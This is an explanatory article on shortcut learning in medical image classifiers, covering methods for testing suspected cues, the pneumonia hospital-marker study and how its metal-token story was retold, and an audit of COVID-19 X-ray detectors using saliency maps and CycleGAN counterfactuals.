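# Shortcuts in medical image classifiers where the artifact first named was only part of the cue

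## How a suspected cue in a medical image is tested

Medical image classifiers are computer programs that estimate, from a picture such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, how likely a patient is to have a given disease. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which learn whichever pixel patterns go with the diagnosis from many labelled examples rather than from a written description of the disease. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not evidence of the disease. Examples include a chest drain, a ruler beside the mole, and the metal letter that one hospital lays on its X-ray plates.

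When researchers find that a classifier relies on a shortcut, they usually attribute it to one artifact, called the named cue. The named cue may account for all or only part of the shortcut. The remaining cue is any non-disease information that still drives the prediction after researchers remove the named cue or hold it constant.

### Where shortcuts come from

Training starts with many images and a list of diagnoses for each. Doctors rarely write these lists specifically for training. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used labels for 230,697 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. The labels came from a program that searches the radiologists' written reports.

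*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a typical network works. A long stack of layers called the backbone turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features (1,024 of them in DenseNet-121, a common design). A last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities fit the labels better. It has no rule for distinguishing lung tissue from a strip of tape, so any feature that improves the fit can gain weight.

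Many features outside the lungs do improve a classifier's predictions. Doctors treat heart disease with pacemakers and collapsed lungs with drains, so these devices appear in images of people with those conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives the example of a specialised cancer hospital, which has more diseased patients than a community hospital and may also have different scanners and protocols. A model that can tell the two hospitals apart can make a useful guess about cancer without finding a tumour. Acquisition differences are those that come from the scanner, its settings, the patient's position, or the processing and compression of the file.

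Two details of chest radiography come up repeatedly, the laterality marker and the projection. A laterality marker, or token, is the metal or printed "L" or "R" that shows which side of the body is which. Its style and position vary between hospitals. Projection is the direction of the beam, which passes from back to front in a PA image and from front to back in an AP image. Patients usually stand for PA images, while AP images are common for bedridden patients because staff can bring a portable machine to the bed. AP projection is therefore associated with serious illness. In the Boston collection, which leans towards intensive care and emergency admissions, 60.5% of the images were portable AP scans.

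Projection does matter to a human reader, though, because it changes how large the heart looks and how easily fluid shows up. In *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024), a radiology resident reading unlabelled X-rays noted that the diagnosis for one of them would depend heavily on whether it was AP or PA.

The usual test scores don't show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because researchers tend to split one collection at random into training and test images. If chest drains accompany collapsed lungs in the training images, they also do in the test images, so a model that relies on the drains still scores well. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) warn in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* that such performance degrades once the shortcut is gone. The most common score is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random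 negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC often falls in an external test, which uses images from a hospital or dataset that supplied no training data. But the drop alone does not identify which cue failed to carry over, because the new hospital has different markers, machines and patients.

### Contained, readable, used

People often confuse three claims about a cue: that the image contains the information, that a model can extract it, and that the model being tested uses it for a specific diagnosis.

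Training a model to predict a suspected cue directly can show that the cue is detectable in the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, did this with patients' race, which radiologists do not know how to identify from a chest X-ray. Their models reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 even within groups of similar body-mass index. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (0.73). Knees do not show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks were presumably using other facts about the patients or the clinics that correlate with diet.

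It is harder to show that a model uses the cue. A common test freezes the backbone of a trained disease model and trains a new last layer to predict, say, race from the features. Success shows that the features contain information about race, but not that the layer making the diagnosis uses it. Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on other backbones. With one trained on chest X-rays of all patients, the new layer recognised race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. With one trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79, and with random, untrained weights they were 0.67 to 0.75. The last two backbones could not have learned to use race in diagnosis, because neither was trained on medical images.

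Kim and colleagues compared how well patient attributes could be predicted from a model's frozen features with how much a disease classifier relied on them. They subtracted from the features everything that a linear formula could predict about one attribute, retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left, and recorded the loss in AUC. Sex was the easiest of the 24 attributes to predict (AUC 0.942), yet removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, the largest loss. A small nonlinear network could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97. The near-zero loss therefore applies to simple classifiers that combine features linearly, and a more flexible one might behave differently.

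Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, reached the same conclusion by altering the training data. They compared models whose features could all be used to predict a patient's age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of life when the training set linked age to the diagnosis, but by only 1.6% when the researchers had balanced age.

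### What each kind of test can show

Researchers use saliency maps and subgroup comparisons to observe a finished model as it is. The other common tests are interventions, in which researchers change one feature of the image or the dataset and check whether the prediction changes.

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a model's output for one image. A bright patch on a metal letter is a good reason to suspect that the model uses the letter, and suspicion often starts this way, but the patch is weak proof. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight mapping methods with four reliability checks in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, and every method failed at least one. On one of the two datasets, five of the eight failed a check of whether the map changes when the model's weights are randomized. In *Post hoc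 Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in the training data, including a hospital tag and a blurred background, so that they knew the right answer in advance. The maps could pick out the tag if the tester already knew to look for it. They did worse on the blur, and they were prone to suggest that a model depended on a cue when it did not.

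Even an accurate map shows only which part of an image influences the model, not which feature of that part matters. Doctors judge glaucoma partly from the proportions of the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. A map that highlights the disc is equally consistent with a model that measures those proportions and one that responds only to the disc's overall size, which Sourget and colleagues point out is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. A map of one image also doesn't represent the whole dataset. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, found several distinct shortcut patterns within single datasets, which one averaged map failed to represent.

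Comparing performance between subgroups is easier. The tester sorts the test images into those with a pacemaker and those without, and compares the AUCs. A large gap means that something about the two groups affects the model's performance, but not necessarily the pacemaker. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that if pacemakers and text markers tend to appear in the same X-rays, the comparison cannot show which of them is the shortcut. People with pacemakers may also be older or sicker, and so harder or easier to diagnose for medical reasons.

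Masking means blacking out part of an image to test how a model performs without it. If a classifier still performs well with the diseased organ masked, other parts of the image must carry information about the label. A new model trained on masked images may learn a cue that the original model did not use, so its success shows only that the cue is available. Testing the original model on masked images comes closer to showing whether it uses the cue, but the black shape is unlike anything in its training images. The shape of the mask can also reveal the label. When Sourget and colleagues masked the optic disc in eye photographs, the AUC fell to 0.58, which looked reassuring. When they instead kept only the disc and enlarged the visible area for one class of patients but not the other, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried.

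Swapping a patch is more precise. The tester copies a marker from one hospital's image onto another's, changes nothing else, and records the change in score. Adebayo and colleagues used a version of this test to check cues they had planted. They took images that lacked the tag and that the model had not assigned to the tag's class, pasted the tag in, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted the model as dependent on the cue if the rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue and class. A swap gives direct evidence that a patch can change this model's output, but it doesn't test anything outside the patch. A clumsy paste also adds edges or brightness differences that may themselves affect the output.

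Matching tests a suspected cue by selecting cases, rather than editing images, so that the groups being compared are alike in scanner, projection, age or whatever else is under suspicion. If the difference in performance then disappears, the matched factors, or something correlated with them, produced it. Glocker and colleagues rebuilt a test set so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. On the original set, their model wrongly gave the all-clear to 23% of Black patients who had some finding, against 20% of patients overall. On the rebuilt set, the figure for Black patients was 20%. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, where the model caught 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. That gap could come from the model, faulty labels or an unrecorded difference between the groups. Testers can match only on recorded factors, and strict matching can quickly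 use up the available cases.

A counterfactual image shows how the same picture would look if one thing about it were different, for example the same chest without its pacemaker. Generative models can produce such images where cutting and pasting would leave a hole. Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers for an enlarged heart on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had pacemakers, then added or removed pacemakers in test images. The predicted probability shifted by 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 on average, so the shift was larger when pacemakers were more strongly correlated with the diagnosis in training. In the 50% set, which was fully balanced, pacemakers carried no information about the diagnosis. The shifts for that classifier went up about as much as down, which suggests that some of them were caused by other changes the generator made. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that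 a generator that has learned the same correlation may alter signs of the disease along with the device.

### Two models and one marker

Even a perfect edit leaves an arithmetic problem. A classifier adds up a score in log odds, then converts it to a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For example, a hypothetical pneumonia classifier might give an X-ray a score of 6, or about 99.8%. The X-ray has a hospital's metal marker in the corner and a border typical of that hospital's scanner.

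In an additive model, the marker adds 2 to the score, the border 3 and the lungs 1. In a redundant model, the score is 6 if the marker or the border is present, and 0 if both are missing.

| Image | Additive model | Redundant model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 6 |
| Marker removed | 4 | 6 |
| Border removed | 3 | 6 |
| Both removed | 1 | 0 |

Removing the marker from the additive model cuts the odds of pneumonia from about 400 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A researcher could correctly report that the model relies on the marker, but 4 of the 6 units remain, and only 1 of those comes from the lungs. A large effect therefore does not show that the marker is the whole cue. Even a drop of all 6 units would not show that, because a model might require the marker and the border together. Removing either one would then bring the score to 0, and two teams testing different artifacts could each attribute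 the entire prediction to their own.

The choice of scale also affects how large the marker's effect appears. Removing the marker lowers the additive model's score by 2 units, but its predicted probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If the image had started at a score of 1, the same 2-unit drop would have lowered the probability from 73% to 27% and reversed the diagnosis.

Removing one suspected cue at a time can miss a shortcut when another cue can take its place. Suppose a model uses only a marker and a border, and either one is enough to produce a score of 6. Removing just the marker or just the border doesn't change the score, so testers could wrongly rule out both. Removing both lowers the score to 0, which is equivalent to a coin flip. Pasting the marker into an image that has neither cue would reveal its effect by raising the score from 0 to 6, but the tester has to know about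 the border to choose such an image. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten suspected cues, each present or absent, make 1,024 versions of a single X-ray.

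## Pneumonia detection and the hospital's metal marker

The best-known marker shortcut comes from a study of whether pneumonia classifiers still work at hospitals that supplied no training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of Indiana hospitals. The researchers trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The experiments give good evidence that the network used the hospital's identity, but they don't show how much of that came from the metal token in the images, although people often retell the study as if the network diagnosed pneumonia by spotting the token.

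Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Part of the gap also comes from labeling, because the program that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

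The AUCs for each combination of training and test data were:

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals (the joint model) scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, about as well as the networks trained on a single hospital. It reached 0.931 only when the test mixed patients from both hospitals, so the gap between 0.931 and 0.815 does not show that it did worse on patients from a new hospital.

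### What the hospital's name is worth

After outside reviewers had read the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a check. They scored every X-ray in the pooled test set by its hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image, and got an AUC of 0.861.

The prevalences and test-set sizes explain why the figure is so high. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and 22,062 from NIH, where 1.2% did. That makes about 2,869 pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai and 265 from NIH, with about 5,519 and 21,797 non-cases, respectively. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.6% of the cases, and NIH supplied 79.8% of the non-cases.

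The AUC compares cases with non-cases in pairs, and a tie counts as half. If every Mount Sinai image gets the same high score and every NIH image the same low one, the pairs divide like this:

| Origin of the two X-rays | Share of pairs | Added to the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Case from Mount Sinai, non-case from NIH | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Both from the same hospital (a tie) | 25.2% | 0.126 |
| Case from NIH, non-case from Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 |

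The total is 0.857. This is slightly below the published 0.861, probably because the prevalences describe the whole collection and the test patients were a sample of it.

The same arithmetic nearly reproduces the joint model's AUC of 0.931. Suppose a model always ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images, and ranks patients within each hospital as well as the joint model did. The 25.2% of pairs from the same hospital would contribute 0.198 to the AUC instead of 0.126, bringing the total to 0.929.

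This match doesn't prove that the network worked that way. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so their lungs may have looked worse, and a network that used only the lungs would also tend to rank them higher. The network trained on Mount Sinai alone had no second hospital for contrast, yet it reached 0.862 on the pooled set. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had to change the relationship between hospital and disease.

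### Moving the pneumonia from one hospital to the other

Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. In every cohort, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The cohorts differed in how many of the cases came from each hospital. The researchers trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients sampled in the same proportions and on the Indiana images. The last column below shows the result of the previous table's calculation for each cohort.

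| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. As the rates moved apart, its score rose on the home data and fell in Indiana.

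This experiment is the strongest evidence that the pneumonia model used hospital identity, because it tests the diagnosis itself and switches which hospital has most of the cases. The home score rose whichever hospital that was. If the network had examined only lungs, and Mount Sinai's lungs looked worse, the score would have risen when the cases were moved to Mount Sinai and fallen when they were moved to NIH. The rise was smaller when NIH had most of the cases, which fits the earlier finding that the joint model ranked NIH patients less accurately than Mount Sinai patients.

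The Indiana half of the result is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.552 to 0.730 for the most lopsided Mount Sinai cohort, which overlaps with the interval of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. The fall may also have another cause. Only about 10 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the most lopsided cohort came from NIH, so the network learned what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from Mount Sinai's sicker patients and looser labels. That could worsen its performance in Indiana even if it never used the hospital as a cue.

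Later work with other hospitals supports the main finding. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a harsher test. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, and 90% of the healthy images came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The test set reversed these proportions. A standard network got 37% of the test images right, below the 50% expected from a coin flip. A rule that used only the hospital would have got 10% right, so the network must have used something else as well as the hospital.

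Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for the same behaviour at the disease rates found in real collections. Using four public collections, they trained classifiers for nine labels on one hospital's X-rays, then added a second hospital's. For each pair of hospitals, they measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, which gave four groups. In 47 of 108 comparisons, the extra data lowered accuracy in the worst of the four groups, even though the test included patients from the added hospital.

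In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify. If the network had only become more or less likely to diagnose disease, accuracy for sick patients would have shifted in the same direction at both hospitals. Pneumonia classifiers often got worse, while classifiers for an enlarged heart almost always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network gains less from identifying the hospital. When they balanced the disease rates before pooling the data, results for the worst group improved in 45 of the 47 cases.

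### How a network recognises a hospital

All of these experiments treat the hospital as a single cue, so they can't show which part of the image reveals it. To study that, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify the hospital. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

They then made activation maps of this hospital detector. The network's last stage divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and the researchers calculated how strongly each region by itself pointed to NIH. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions (range 21 to 49) each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners and the laterality markers were especially influential.

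The well-known pictures of a highlighted metal marker come from a second version of these maps. Most regions strongly indicated NIH, so a plain map would have been bright nearly everywhere. The researchers subtracted the image's average from every region to make the strongest features visible. This made the marker stand out, but it also hid the weaker evidence spread over the rest of the image. A reader who sees only these pictures could easily conclude that the network relied on the marker and little else.

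Zech and colleagues wrote that markers differed between hospitals in ways that made the hospital trivial to identify, but that the networks "did not require this indicator" because most regions of an image contained signs of its origin. They suggested that networks could rely on differences in scanning protocol, image processing or file compression. The same sentence about the marker appears in their July 2018 preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, four months before the journal version.

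The count of 35.7 regions is weaker support for this than it seems. The network's earlier layers mix information from surrounding pixels into each region of the grid, so a marker in one corner can affect the regions next to it. Two later studies avoided this problem by cropping or masking the image before the network received it.

Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, using only a square at its centre, where a marker is unlikely to be. The collections were NIH, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and PadChest, which is Spanish. Given the middle 128 by 128 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, networks were right 99.4% of the time. Given only the middle 8 by 8 pixels, less than a five-hundredth of the image's area, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From those 8 by 8 pixels, they could also separate images in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert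 from those in NIH or PadChest with 99.6% accuracy.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used the same four collections. They saved all the images in one file format at one size, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the top two corners. Their best network reached an F1 score of 99.3%. The F1 score combines missed and mistaken identifications, and with four groups of equal size it is close to the percentage correct. When they blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels beside them, the score was 99.0%.

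Dack and Dai also tested which remaining features revealed an image's source. Outlines of the organs alone gave 88.6%, so the shape and position of the body carry some of the information. Cutting the lung crops into patches and shuffling them barely changed the score (97.8%). Shuffling every pixel, which destroys shape and texture but keeps the overall mix of light and dark, lowered it to 62.5%, still well above chance. They conclude that brightness and texture carry most of the signal. These could come from the scanner or from how each collection's publisher processed the files before release, and this test can't separate the two. Either way, removing the marker would leave plenty of other clues to the source.

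These results show that the information is available, but not that a pneumonia model uses it. Compton and colleagues also found that they could identify the hospital almost perfectly from their disease classifiers' features, even for hospitals missing from the training data. But as they note, even an untrained network's features tend to group hip radiographs by scanner.

### Two departments in one hospital

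Zech and colleagues found similar differences inside Mount Sinai. They trained another network to identify whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

The researchers learned why only when they examined the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the emergency images with the greyscale inverted, so that air appeared white, and these images had distinctive printed text for the side of the body and the portable scanner. These differences are obvious once pointed out, but nobody had noticed them in the training data. Training and testing within a single hospital therefore doesn't remove the problem.

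Even perfect recognition of the department would do little to help a model predict pneumonia in these data. The hospital's pneumonia rates imply that ranking the test patients by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51, because the wards supplied about 94% of the patients with pneumonia and about 92% of those without it. Ranking patients by whether they came from NIH or Mount Sinai gives an AUC of 0.86, because the two hospitals' disease rates differ almost thirtyfold. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia model used the department.

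### How the token became the explanation

Popular accounts of the study usually describe the pneumonia model as looking at a metal token. Part of the confusion may come from the original figure. Its caption describes a network that "has learned to detect a metal token" and explains that models can use such features to predict disease indirectly when the two are correlated. The heading makes clear that this network was trained to recognise hospitals, but without it the caption reads like a description of the pneumonia model.

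Zech's blog post about the preprint, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, comes closer to supporting the popular version because its maps come from a model trained to diagnose disease. In one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart as well as the printed word "PORTABLE", the laterality marker and the edges of the image. In another patient, the area around the marker lowered the model's estimate, apparently because it indicated an ordinary scanner.

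The pneumonia examples were more worrying. The model gave one X-ray a 5% chance of pneumonia, which put it in the top 2.5% of the collection. The suspicious patches were in the lower right lung, but two of the most concerning areas lowered the predicted probability, and the lower edges of the image raised it most. In another patient's X-ray, the edges again contributed heavily, and the "PORTABLE" label and the markers contributed to a lesser extent.

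These maps suggest that markers can affect a pneumonia prediction, but through a different shortcut from the one in the retellings. The model in the blog post had trained only on NIH images, so a marker could not help it by identifying the hospital. It could help by showing that staff had brought a portable machine to the bedside of a very sick patient. Zech points out that doctors everywhere order bedside scans for the sickest patients, so this association would probably hold at other hospitals, and a model that relied on it might pass an external test. The joint model's advantage, by contrast, came from the difference between two hospitals and was useless at a third.

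The blog's evidence is also limited to a few selected images, and saliency maps are weak proof even in larger numbers. NIH's records did not indicate which X-rays were portable, so Zech could not check how closely portable scans were associated with each disease.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), an influential review, later described the two networks as if they were one. In its account, a pneumonia classifier could tell hospitals apart almost without error, "e.g. by detecting a hospital-specific metal token", and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict fairly well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The central idea is right, and the "e.g." leaves room for other cues, but the almost errorless recognition came from the hospital detector, which was not trained to diagnose disease.

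The remark about learning little is also hard to reconcile with the joint model's scores. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone, where a hospital cue is no help. In Indiana it was 0.815, and because all the patients there were outpatients, a cue for bedside scans could hardly have helped either. With only 39 Indiana cases, the margin of error is wide (0.745 to 0.885), but even the low end is far above chance. Age or other patient traits may account for part of this performance. Still, the network most likely learned a fair amount about pneumonia and also used the hospital whenever that improved its score.

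A year later, *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021) reported, without the "e.g.", that Zech's team found the pneumonia system "had unexpectedly learned to identify metal tokens". The wording closely resembles the review's, in which the model "had unexpectedly learned to identify particular hospital systems". The later paper may have adapted that sentence and replaced the hospital with the token, which turns one example of a cue into the whole finding. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) is more careful. It shows X-rays with red arrows pointing at "hospital tokens" and describes these as cues that a model could use, though it also calls them typical examples of shortcut learning.

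None of these accounts rests on an experiment with the marker itself. Zech and colleagues did not erase the marker from the pneumonia model's inputs, or paste a Mount Sinai marker onto an NIH image to see whether the predicted risk went up. Researchers later made such swaps with COVID-19 detectors, but how much the marker contributed to the pneumonia model's predictions is unknown. Erasing it might not have answered this, because the model could still have identified the hospital from the brightness and texture of the lungs. Pasting in the other hospital's marker would have been more informative, because the marker would then have pointed to one hospital and the rest of the image to the other.

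## COVID-19 detectors: laterality markers and generated counterfactual images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams published classifiers that seemed to detect the disease almost perfectly from a chest X-ray. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it relied on. The figures given here come from the preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021. Unlike Zech and colleagues, they edited the laterality markers, and in some images swapping the marker changed the score enormously. But when they removed the marker from one COVID-positive image, its predicted probability was still almost 99%, so the marker was not the whole cue.

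DeGrave's team audited a replica because the original COVID-19 detectors were hard to get. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that other teams had published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models. The replica was a DenseNet-121 trained first on ImageNet's everyday photographs and then on X-rays labelled for COVID-19 and 14 other findings. The researchers also trained several variations on it to account for randomness in training.

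### Two datasets in which the source gives away the diagnosis

For their first dataset, the researchers copied how other teams had gathered images. The COVID-19 cases came from a public GitHub repository of X-rays taken from websites and figures in scientific papers. Of its 408 X-rays, 312 showed COVID-19. The negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used.

The second dataset was meant as a fairer test. All its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. The 96,270 negative X-rays were from PadChest, supplied by one hospital, and the 1,596 positive ones were from BIMCV-COVID-19+, supplied by several. The same research team had published both collections, though the images dated from different periods.

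In both datasets, the source of an image almost completely determined its diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the COVID-19 label as reliably as the disease itself does. Ranking the images by source alone would give an AUC of 1.0 on the Valencia dataset and 0.9996 on the NIH–GitHub dataset, which falls short of 1.0 only because of the 96 GitHub images without COVID-19. Ranking by source gave an AUC of 0.861 for Zech and colleagues' two hospitals.

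This difference affects what a network learns. Mount Sinai had thousands of patients without pneumonia, and a network that used only the hospital would have misclassified them, so it could reduce its errors by also using lung features. In the COVID-19 data, a network can avoid almost all errors by recognising the source alone.

Worst-case confounding also rules out a popular remedy, training a model until its features no longer show where an image came from. If source and diagnosis coincide, removing information about the source also removes information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should instead contribute both positive and negative cases.

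The network trained on the NIH–GitHub dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from its own sources and 0.76 on the Valencia images. The AUC of a network trained on the Valencia images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when DeGrave and colleagues tested it on the NIH–GitHub images, so drawing all the training images from one region did not prevent the drop. The 0.992 is based on few patients, since the researchers held back a tenth of the GitHub images for testing, or about 30 with COVID-19.

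The preprint describes the fall in AUC from 0.992 to 0.76 as a loss of half the model's predictive performance. This is about right if performance is measured as AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing, since that margin shrank from 0.492 to 0.26. A 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School reported that accuracy had been "reduced by half", which is a much larger loss, because halving an AUC of 0.992 would leave the model no better than chance.

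The researchers also tested a simpler network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of ready-made image features) to see whether the drop occurred because large networks are unusually prone to shortcuts. Both of these models also did much worse on the other dataset.

The performance gap might also have arisen because "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. An X-ray printed in a paper probably shows visible disease, while a Valencia patient counted as positive after a laboratory test, even with clear lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.973 on Valencia images and 0.74 on the NIH–GitHub images, so most of the gap remained.

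However, that check covers only networks trained on the Valencia data. The score of the network trained on GitHub's conspicuous cases may have dropped from 0.992 partly because many Valencia patients had few visible signs of disease in their lungs.

### What the saliency maps highlighted

To look for specific shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps with a method called expected gradients. It blends an X-ray with COVID-negative images from the training data in steps and measures how strongly each pixel affects the score at each one.

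Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, or the arrows and other annotations found only on the GitHub images. The map for one COVID-positive X-ray was brightest in the bottom corners. The map for another highlighted only the diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs, which radiologists don't routinely check for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the diaphragm, heart outline and image edges reflect differences in posture and projection. This is plausible, but the maps alone can't confirm it.

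Since other researchers had found saliency maps unreliable, the team checked whether the highlighted pixels affected the network's score. In 100 images that the network had classified as negative, they replaced the most highlighted tenth of the pixels with the corresponding pixels of an average COVID-positive image. This changed the score more than replacing the same number of random pixels. They also suggest that when saliency maps miss the diseased area, as Arun and colleagues found they often do, the maps may be accurate and the model may not be using the disease.

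The check supports the maps as a whole, but it does not show how much a marker, a corner and part of a lung each contributed, because a tenth of the pixels can include all three.

### How a CycleGAN turns a negative X-ray into a positive one

The team used a CycleGAN to find out what would have to change in a negative X-ray to make it look positive. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced this image-translation method and used it to turn horses into zebras and summer landscapes into winter ones. The method needs only a collection of each kind of image, not matching pairs. This suits medical images because no hospital can X-ray the same patient at the same moment with and without COVID-19.

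A CycleGAN contains four networks. One generator, G, turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Each generator is trained against a discriminator, which receives real and generated images of the target kind and estimates the probability that each is real.

Take a negative X-ray, x, and a real positive one, y. G converts x into a new image, G(x), and the discriminator D scores both G(x) and y. The adversarial loss for these two images is:

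log D(y) + log(1 − D(G(x)))

Suppose D gives the real image a 90% chance of being real and the generated one a 20% chance. The loss is then log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. Training adjusts D to raise this number and G to lower it. If G improves until D gives its image a 50% chance, the loss falls to about −0.80. Ideally, G's images end up with the same statistical properties as real positive images. F trains against its own discriminator in the same way.

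The adversarial loss doesn't require G(x) to show the same patient as x. G could satisfy D by swapping each patient's X-ray for that of an unrelated patient with COVID-19, or by producing one convincing image over and over. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss. F converts G(x) back into a negative image, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the result and those of the original:

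|F(G(x)) − x|

If G discarded the shape of the patient's ribs, F could not restore it, and the loss would be high. The same calculation is also done in reverse, starting from y. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses, while the formula in the COVID-19 preprint weights them all equally. Each of the COVID-19 CycleGANs took about a week to train on one graphics processor.

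The cycle-consistency loss penalizes changes that F can't undo, but it doesn't require changes to be small. G can brighten the lungs, darken a border and replace a marker in a single image, as long as F learns to reverse all three.

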